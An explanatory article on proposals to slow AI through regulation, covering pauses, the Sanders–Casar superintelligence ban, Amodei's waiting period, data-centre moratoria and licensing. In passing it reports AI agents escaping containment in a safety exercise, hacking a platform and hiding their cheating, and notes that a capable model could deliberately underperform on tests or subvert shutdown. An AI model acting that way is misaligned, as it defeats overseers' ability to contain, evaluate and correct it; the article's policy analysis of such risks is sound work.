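# Slowing AI research through heavy government regulation

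## What it means to slow AI by regulating it heavily

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control want governments to slow its development by law. They propose temporary halts, bans, licences, and limits on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Heavy regulation is a loose term for rules strict or costly enough to slow AI development as a whole, whether or not that is their stated aim. Few people make slowing AI their main cause, so those who do rely on larger groups that oppose AI for other reasons, such as unions worried about jobs and civil-liberties groups worried about surveillance. The political conflict is most intense in the United States.

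The case for delay is that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, could outpace alignment research, which tries to make them reliably do what their makers intend. Somebody would then build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, before anyone knew how to control it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence is six years away and alignment research needs ten. A law that delayed superintelligence by four years would close the gap, but it would achieve nothing if it also delayed alignment research by four years. The case therefore depends on the law slowing mainly capabilities research and on people using the extra time for alignment research, as well as on AI being dangerous.

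### Alexander's question

Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, posted on the blog Astral Codex Ten on 8 August 2022, was an early public discussion of slowing AI through regulation. Alexander asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly community, with Exxon doing "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace doing "fossil fuel safety", and everyone going to the same parties. He wrote that AI already worked like that. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI, and people worried about AI had helped to found both companies. Yet many safety researchers believed that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence and that delay was the best hope. Alexander asked why they did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies, and push for regulation.

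The argument for agitating for regulation applied whether a campaigner trusted the government to regulate well or merely expected it to produce burdensome rules that would hamstring the industry. Alexander's two examples were the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and American restrictions on nuclear power, which he said had "effectively stopped their respective industries".

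He wrote only briefly about alliances. He expected things to get "really crazy" some time before AI threatened humanity's existence, and thought a constituency for doing something might grow. Safety advocates could then form a coalition with campaigners against biased algorithms, conservatives hostile to technology, organised labour, and civil libertarians opposed to surveillance. He did not ask what each group would want in return, or whether the rules they wanted would slow the research that safety advocates fear. He also suggested some other routes: rules written with the biggest companies, so that only they could work on human-level AI, and only slowly; data-ownership rules that would deprive developers of training material; and government-backed safety standards.

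Alexander mostly opposed fighting the AI companies. He argued that shaming them would hurt the ones capable of shame and give the lead to firms that cared less about safety. The leading companies paid for good safety work and gave their safety teams access to the newest models. Ordinary AI researchers might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. He called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim" and named China, which American rules do not bind, as the biggest problem. He raised the coalition plan as an option in the post but did not recommend it.

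Jeffrey Heninger's reply, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, offered another reason why safety and capabilities researchers are friendly with each other. Both groups want a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for building it. Oil firms and environmentalists have no such common goal. One might add that safety advocates and conservatives hostile to technology don't have one either.

### Grace's reply

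In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained that the safety community had dismissed the idea of slowing AI with hardly any thought. She tentatively supported it.

She counted three things as slowing dangerous AI: reducing the speed of progress in general, as a decline in funding would; shifting effort from riskier work, such as very large models, to other projects; and halting work on a category of system until developers have strong confidence in its safety, which for some systems might mean forever. Her phrase therefore covers both actions meant to slow AI in general and requirements that a specific development be safe before it goes ahead, which slow progress as a by-product. The difference matters in politics because a legislator can vote for a safety requirement without saying that AI should go slower.

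Grace responded to the worry that regulators would not understand AI by arguing that they could slow it down with little understanding. Speeding up a particular thing requires knowledge of it, she argued, whereas botched rules usually just make many things slower than people hoped. She also thought restraint was not unusual. In one of her examples, the US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example also shows the harm a delay can do. She thought even a short delay would be worthwhile, because one extra year is eight billion person-years, of which people would need to use only a small fraction well, and because public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic arrived.

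Grace also objected to the word "we". Lobbying for slower AI could betray friends in the AI companies only if the safety community did the lobbying, and many other people have a stake in the outcome but no such friendships to lose. She did not develop this into a coalition plan, but it removes one of Alexander's main reasons for avoiding one.

She used a small game to model competition between developers. Two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. With no risk of catastrophe, building is always the better choice. Now suppose that if either or both build, there is a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10. Building alone then loses 1 on average, while nobody loses anything if both hold back. But if the rival builds, holding back loses 10 and building loses only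 6 on average, so the best move is to copy the rival. With the same payoffs, building is better whatever the rival does when the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and worse whatever the rival does when it is above 90%.

Grace stressed that such numbers are made up. Extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of the research, and a larger loss would lower the 45% figure. The middle range still helps explain why people turn to law when voluntary restraint is available. Two developers who would each stop if the other did can both stop once a rule binds them.

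Critics of this approach object that other countries would continue developing AI, and that unused chips and methods would accumulate during a pause, allowing a sudden jump afterwards. They also argue that the rules would entrench the largest firms and hamper safety research, and that people would die waiting for cures AI might bring.

### What each kind of rule would forbid

Campaigners and legislators use several words for slowing AI that do not mean the same thing. Suppose a developer called Larch sells a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, was 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations), or a hundred trillion trillion. Larch plans to release a successor next spring with ten times as much. Training compute appeals to people who draft laws because they can write a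 number into a statute, called a compute threshold, above which legal duties apply.

Under a slowdown, Larch can continue development and nothing in particular is forbidden, but audits, paperwork and waits for building permits delay the successor from spring to, say, the following winter. Ordinary regulation delays many industries in this way, often by accident.

A pause is a temporary stop to developing systems above a stated level. If the level is 10^26 FLOP, Larch may not train the successor until the pause ends, but it may keep selling its present model and training smaller ones. Alexander noted in a later post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would also sign. A freeze on building data centres is usually called a moratorium, and it would affect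 Larch indirectly by making computers scarce.

A ban sets no date or condition for starting again. A ban on superintelligence would still let Larch train the successor as long as it fell short of the legal definition, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on that definition.

A targeted safety rule lets Larch build a model of any size but attaches a condition to a specific step. For example, before releasing a model, Larch might have to show an independent tester that operators can shut it down. If the model passes on the first try, the rule delays its release by a few weeks, but if it fails, Larch can't release it until it passes.

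These categories overlap, because a rule's effect depends more on how strict it is than on what it is called. A safety test that no developer can pass works as a pause, and a pause until someone proves AI safe could last as long as a ban.

It also matters which government makes the rule. American states can regulate AI until Congress passes a law that overrides theirs, which is called preemption. If Larch's home state required the shutdown test, and Congress then preempted state AI laws without requiring a test of its own, Larch would not have to run one.

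### From blogs to Congress

In 2022, the discussion about slowing AI through regulation was pessimistic and limited to a few bloggers and researchers. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected any push for regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like scientific research and the jobs and cures it produces.

By October 2026, even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026). President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Senator Bernie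 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

In a Senate floor speech after the November midterm elections, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". As Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, he spoke of job security, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, and of his larger fear that AI could escape human control. Several of the groups on Alexander's 2022 list could have heard their own concerns in the speech.

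### What the polls show

Byrnes was wrong about voters, or at least he is now. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults on the pace of AI development. Of these, 64% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 points and reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. The pace question measures unease, though, and a person who thinks AI is moving too fast can still oppose every proposed bill.

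Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, covered policy more directly. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Given four options for how American AI companies should handle the pace of development, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. On a separate question, 86% favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. That wording presents slower development as a drawback, but the many people who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see it as one.

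Other polls found far more support for a pause. The firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and over two-thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reported. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so many people must have endorsed both. Quinnipiac's figure was much lower, at 30%, probably because its respondents had to choose one option, and much of the support for a pause is really support for anything slower than the present pace. This is a guess, since the samples and wordings differ, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a consistent finding in September 2026, that Americans wanted to slow AI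 development but not stop it.

These numbers vary a good deal with the wording of the question. Roser (2026) therefore compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Although the figures varied, negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

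Mandatory safety standards seem to be the most popular kind of rule. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred them to every alternative offered, and preempting state AI laws was the least popular proposal. The institute is an advocacy group, but the result is consistent with Quinnipiac's 86%. This preference is awkward for anyone whose real aim is delay, because a safety standard might hold Larch up for years or only a few hours, depending on the test.

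Most of the public do not start from the safety advocates' fear either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The fear of extinction has also become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end the human race. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned.

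## Pauses, bans and limits on data centres

Several politicians and one AI executive have proposed rules whose main purpose is to delay AI research. The most drastic is a bill to ban superintelligence. A much milder proposal would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Many towns and some legislators also want to freeze data centre construction, often for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence.

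### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its temporary pause covers far more systems than its permanent ban.

The ban would forbid anyone in the United States to build or deploy superintelligence. As Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill defines this as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Because the ban is permanent, a developer who discovered how to control such a system would still need Congress to change the law before building it.

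The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Larch's present model used ten times that many, and its successor would use a hundred times as many. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

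After the pause, developers would have to submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing one to the public. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would also need a charter from the department, in effect a licence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released three weeks before the bill, lists further duties for the department. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifetimes and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

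The pause has no fixed length, so it would last as long as the government took to set up a department. As a rough comparison, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. At that speed the pause would last about two and a half years. But the president would choose the department's leaders, so a president who disliked the pause could make it much shorter by filling the posts quickly and publishing thin rules, while one who liked it could extend it for years by leaving posts empty.

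Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's safety systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a similar bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. But private member's bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

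### Could a regulator apply the definition?

The ban covers building superintelligence as well as deploying it, so a regulator would have to judge whether a system is superintelligent before it exists. This is hard because the definition describes what a system can do, and nobody can measure that until it is trained. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger model will improve on average, but they are worse at forecasting which particular abilities it will gain.

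Even a finished system is difficult to compare with humans. Suppose the department draws up a list of 1,000 tasks, and Larch's successor beats the average adult on 700 of them and the best specialist on 200. It would count as superintelligence if "human cognitive performance" means the average adult's, but not if it means the best specialist's. The result would also depend on the choice of tasks, since a list full of mathematics and programming would favour the model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". If the standard is the average adult, the ban might therefore cover models that companies already sell. The sponsors seem to have narrowed the wording a little. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks,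 whereas the bill covers only those that do better than humans in most of them.

Nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Evaluators would have to test for component skills, such as breaking into secure computers, and then judge whether those skills together would be enough. The answer would also depend on circumstances, because a model that is harmless in a sealed laboratory might be dangerous with control of a power grid. A model capable of planning a takeover might well be able to do badly on the test on purpose.

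The bill partly avoids these problems with what Casar called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Evaluators can test for these more easily than for superintelligence. Congress used a similar method in 1994, when it banned semi-automatic assault weapons partly by listing their features.

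Existing models may already have some of these characteristics. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That looks a lot like deceiving humans. Press accounts differ on what would happen to a system that shows a precursor. Roll Call describes a ban on such systems, which might outlaw some current models. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which would lead only to closer inspection.

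A regulator would probably rely on the compute threshold, because officials can estimate a training run's size in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the planned number of days. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar figure. According to CongressDocket, the bill also let the energy secretary write a different definition of an advanced system, subject to Congress's approval. A procedure like this is useful because a fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, in three years a model trained with just under 10^25 operations would be about as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^25 today.

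The prison terms also make the vagueness a legal problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, and a developer could argue that nobody knows beforehand whether a training run will produce superintelligence. Prosecutors could more easily prove a case against someone who trained a model above the threshold during the pause, or released one without approval afterwards. So the permanent ban would work mostly as an instruction to the department about which plans to refuse. How much it slowed AI would depend on whether officials refused plans just because they couldn't rule out superintelligence.

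### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. But in the sequel, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier.

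Amodei's proposed speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help researchers build better models, which then help build even better ones. Each generation could arrive faster than the last. A company that had trained a new frontier model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in its own AI research. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

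For Larch, this would be very different from a pause. It could train the successor on schedule and sell it to customers immediately. Its researchers could keep using the older model to develop the one after that, and would only have to keep the new model out of that work for 60 days. The wait would then end, regardless of what anyone had learned during it. The Sanders–Casar pause would stop the training run itself and last until a regulator had written rules.

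Dewi Gould and J Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait before using a new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The estimates come from a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

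Suppose the old model makes Larch's researchers three times as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one makes them three and a half times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, they do work that would take 180 days without AI. With the new model, they would have finished it in about 51 days, so the wait delays Larch by only about nine days. If the new model made them six times as fast, they would have finished in 30 days, and the delay would be 30 days. Larch loses time again with every new generation, so the total delay can exceed 60 days.

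Amodei argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The estimated delay from a 60-day wait is about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait nearly six months each time to gain a full year. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody knows well.

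However, the wait would matter much more if progress became explosive. If models could produce a successor within a week, Larch could go through about 50 generations a year without the rule. With a 60-day wait, a new generation could contribute to the next only about six times a year, although older models would keep working in between. The rule would therefore be more useful as protection against a runaway process than as a way to gain years. Even then, it would need careful drafting, because a company that trains its models continuously could argue that it had never finished one and that the waiting period had never begun.

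No law currently requires a wait, but Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), so investors evidently did not expect these steps to cost it much.

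Some safety advocates found the promise far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed that Anthropic would produce six more generations of models once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, called the essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small.

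### Freezing data centres

A data-centre moratorium restricts the machines rather than the models. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the federal version in March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill. It would halt "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Such a freeze is fairly easy to police, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide.

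The moratorium would end only when Congress passed a law on AI that expressly lifted it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026), that law would have to cover safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards. Campaigners now need a majority in Congress to get any rules at all, whereas under the moratorium the industry would need a majority to get the freeze lifted. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* says that a national freeze would give local opponents a reprieve and give leverage to people campaigning on AI safety, child welfare and labour rights.

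The sponsors appealed to several of these groups. Their *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a 2023 open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez talked instead about surveillance by immigration agents, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and by late April the bill had no cosponsors.

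Opponents of data centres have done better locally. In September 2025, hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, about a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. The township has about 8,000 residents. More than a hundred people spoke against the project, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. The township adopted a six-month moratorium that November, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI reported that the news outlet Heatmap had counted more than 25 projects nationwide that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Those projects represented over $50 billion of spending.

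By spring 2026, legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres. In November, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. These results probably overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. They are also weak evidence of support for slowing AI. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell mentioned water, which data centres use in fairly small amounts compared with factories or farms. Others worried about electricity prices or losing the area's rural character. Unions are split because some of their members build data centres.

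### From a refused permit to a slower model

A refused permit can slow AI research, but only years later. Suppose Larch wants to build a data centre to train its model after next, and a county board refuses the permit in early 2027. Larch's existing computers keep running, and its next model comes out in the spring as planned because the chips for it are already in place. If a data centre takes two years to build and connect to the grid, the refusal first affects Larch's research in early 2029, when the company has fewer chips than it had planned for.

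Training time is the number of operations needed divided by the number that all the chips together perform each second. If the later model needs 10^28 operations and each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a million chips can train it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If half of those chips were meant for the building that the county refused, training on the other half takes about 231 days. In that case, the board's 2027 decision delays a 2029 model by nearly four months.

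Larch could reduce the delay. It could move some of the chips it uses for customers' queries and small experiments to the training run, though this would reduce its revenue or slow its research. It could also look for methods that need less computing. If the moratorium let it put newer chips into its old buildings, its computing power would continue to grow even without construction, which is why the word "upgrading" in the federal bill is important.

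The easiest way around a local block is to build somewhere else. After one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away in Stokes County. A training run doesn't have to be near the people who will use the model, so any place with enough land and power will do. Heatmap found that developers cancelled 40% of the projects that met local opposition. If Larch proposed the same building in three counties, and each had an independent 40% chance of stopping it, the chance that all three would stop it would be about 6%. Larch would still lose some time and money, and would lose more as willing counties became scarce.

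A state moratorium is harder to avoid than a local one, and a federal one is harder still, but companies can also build abroad. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The federal moratorium bill addresses this problem by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries that lack their own protections against AI's dangers. Without some such measure, a national freeze could move construction to other countries, just as a county's freeze could move it to other counties.

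### Prospects in the new Congress

Both of Sanders's bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Fortune report said the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances will improve somewhat in January, when Democrats take over the majorities, control the committees and decide which bills get hearings and votes. In the Senate, though, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a pause would need Republican support as well as a largely united Democratic Party.

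There are signs of support outside the party's progressive wing. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a moderate Democrat, has called for a pause. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator from Missouri, said the sponsors of the data-centre moratorium were getting at "the real concern people have", a sympathetic comment that does not commit him to supporting it. Even some people who fear superintelligence have reservations about a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but said it preferred a "more measured approach".

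President Trump would probably veto a ban or a pause. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A week later he issued an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). To override a veto, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a federal pause before then would need his consent or a very large number of Republican votes.

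The president does not oppose every measure. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that encourages companies to accept outside evaluators. The president might therefore sign a law on testing or reporting, even though he would not sign a pause. Congress could also attach a modest rule to a spending or defence bill that he would be reluctant to veto.

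State and local limits on data centres do not need the president's signature. Congress could preempt them, but the incoming Democratic majorities are unlikely to vote for that.

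## Licensing the most capable models

After the Sanders–Casar pause ended, developers would still need the new department's approval to release an advanced system. Many people who reject a pause have supported such licensing. It delays one model at a time, and the developer can continue once it has satisfied the regulator. How much licensing slows AI depends on how long approval takes and whether developers need permission before training a model or only before releasing it.

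Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call such rules approval regulation. The developer has to test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may go ahead. The American rules for new drugs and aircraft work this way, whereas many other laws require tests without giving anyone a veto, or require a permit without tests.

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked US senators for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could also take a licence away, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That July, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They thought licensing the models of the day might be excessive, but could become justified if models began to pose severe risks to public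 safety.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent licensing body. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The proposal therefore addressed the concerns of people worried about superintelligence and those of civil-liberties groups, to whom facial recognition matters a great deal.

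Congress did not pass the licensing proposal. By May 2025, Altman was urging senators to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake" (Fortune, 2025). Licensing returned to the debate in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### From application to approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) contains an unusually detailed plan for a licence, adapted from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The licence would cover any model a developer intends to train with more than 10^26 operations. Larch's successor model, at 10^27, is ten times that threshold. Officials could also call in a model slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design.

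Larch would first apply for permission to train, describing the model's architecture, training data, training schedule and safety measures. It would also have to show that its data centres could keep out thieves, because even an approved model is dangerous if stolen. Finally, it would forecast, with a margin of error, how well the model would perform at each checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training). A board of agency officials and independent experts would review the application, and Larch could not start training until the board approved it.

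The forecasts help the regulator notice surprises. Suppose Larch predicts that the half-trained model will score between 60% and 70% on a test of hacking skill, and it scores 85%. Larch would have to revise its later forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. The board could halt the run in an extreme case, such as a model that matches the best existing ones when only a third trained. These consequences discourage Larch from forecasting too low, while the more expensive precautions needed for a more capable model discourage it from forecasting too high.

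While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, and Larch plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one. The requirements can be as specific as those in aviation, where an aircraft's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions because of its novel features. An AI requirement might be that skilled testers get usable help with a nerve agent in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts. After training, Larch runs the experiments and the agency verifies them. The approval would state how Larch may deploy the model, so permission to sell it to screened companies would not necessarily allow a public chatbot.

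Other plans give the testing to a government agency or to government-authorised private firms. A developer knows its own model best but wants it to pass. A private tester that the developer chooses and pays may be lenient in order to be hired again.

If the agency refused, Larch could modify the model and reapply, or go to court. American courts can overturn agency decisions that lack a reasoned basis. Larch might also argue that a model's output is speech and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to license it. But a lawsuit can easily last a year, and by then the model would be well behind its competitors, so a fast decision would help Larch more than a right of appeal.

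A regulator could also revoke a licence if a model turned out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested. Larch would then have to switch the model off, which it can do as long as the model runs only on computers Larch controls. A regulator could punish companies that break the rules by fining them or refusing them access to the market. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology firms often treat fines as a budget item, whereas a drug company can't sell a new drug without approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company that expects to apply again also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator.

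### Where the delay arises

In drug regulation, most of the cost comes from the required experiments, and little of it from the agency's decision. The same might be true for AI, but a licence to train would add waiting time of its own. Here is an invented schedule for Larch's successor, in months:

| Step | Without a licence | With a licence | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before training | 0 | 3 | 3 |
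| Training, with one forced halt | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Tests before release | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 6 |

Writing the list of requirements adds no delay in this case, because it happens during training. Four of the six months of delay come before Larch has a finished model and slow its research. The last two mostly delay its customers, because Larch's own researchers can use the model as soon as training ends.

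A licence that Larch needed only for release would therefore do little to slow capabilities research, except by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Amodei's proposed waiting period would do almost the reverse, delaying research use but not sales. For delaying superintelligence, the licence to train matters much more than the licence to release.

Anderljung and colleagues gave other reasons why a release licence may be inadequate. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use unreleased models internally and test them with outside workers. Developers may never sell some models, and instead use them to invent other things to sell. Licences for development exist, though they are less common than licences for sale. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and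 accept inspections. A licence to train is difficult to assess because the regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, relying heavily on the developer's forecasts.

Delays can also add up over several generations of models. If Larch can't apply to train its next model until the current one is finished, each review delays it by at least three months, or nine months over three generations. If the board reviews the next application while the current model is training, most of that delay disappears. A regulator could thus halve or double the slowdown without changing its safety standard.

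Staffing matters just as much. If the agency can assess four models a year and developers submit six, the backlog grows by two a year. After two years, four models are waiting and a new applicant has to wait a year for its turn. A cut in the agency's budget would slow AI further.

Understaffing would have the opposite effect under the plan OpenAI published in June 2026. The plan would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). An overwhelmed agency could therefore delay a release only until the deadline. A licensing law needs to specify what happens when the regulator hasn't answered, and that clause could affect the pace of AI more than the safety standard does.

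### What a compute threshold catches

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data). For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters.

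Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^25. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above it. Meta released models of roughly these sizes in 2024. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold and presumes that a general-purpose model above it poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties, but doesn't need a licence.

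The faster training methods improve, the sooner a fixed threshold goes out of date. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, then after t months a model trained at the threshold will be as capable as one trained today with 2^(t/h) times as much compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimate that h is about eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. If h is eight months, a model trained at the threshold in two years would match one trained today with eight times as much compute, or 8 × 10^25 operations. The multiple would be about 3 if h were 14 months and about 28 if it were 5. The study's data end in 2023. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, so h may well be shorter today.

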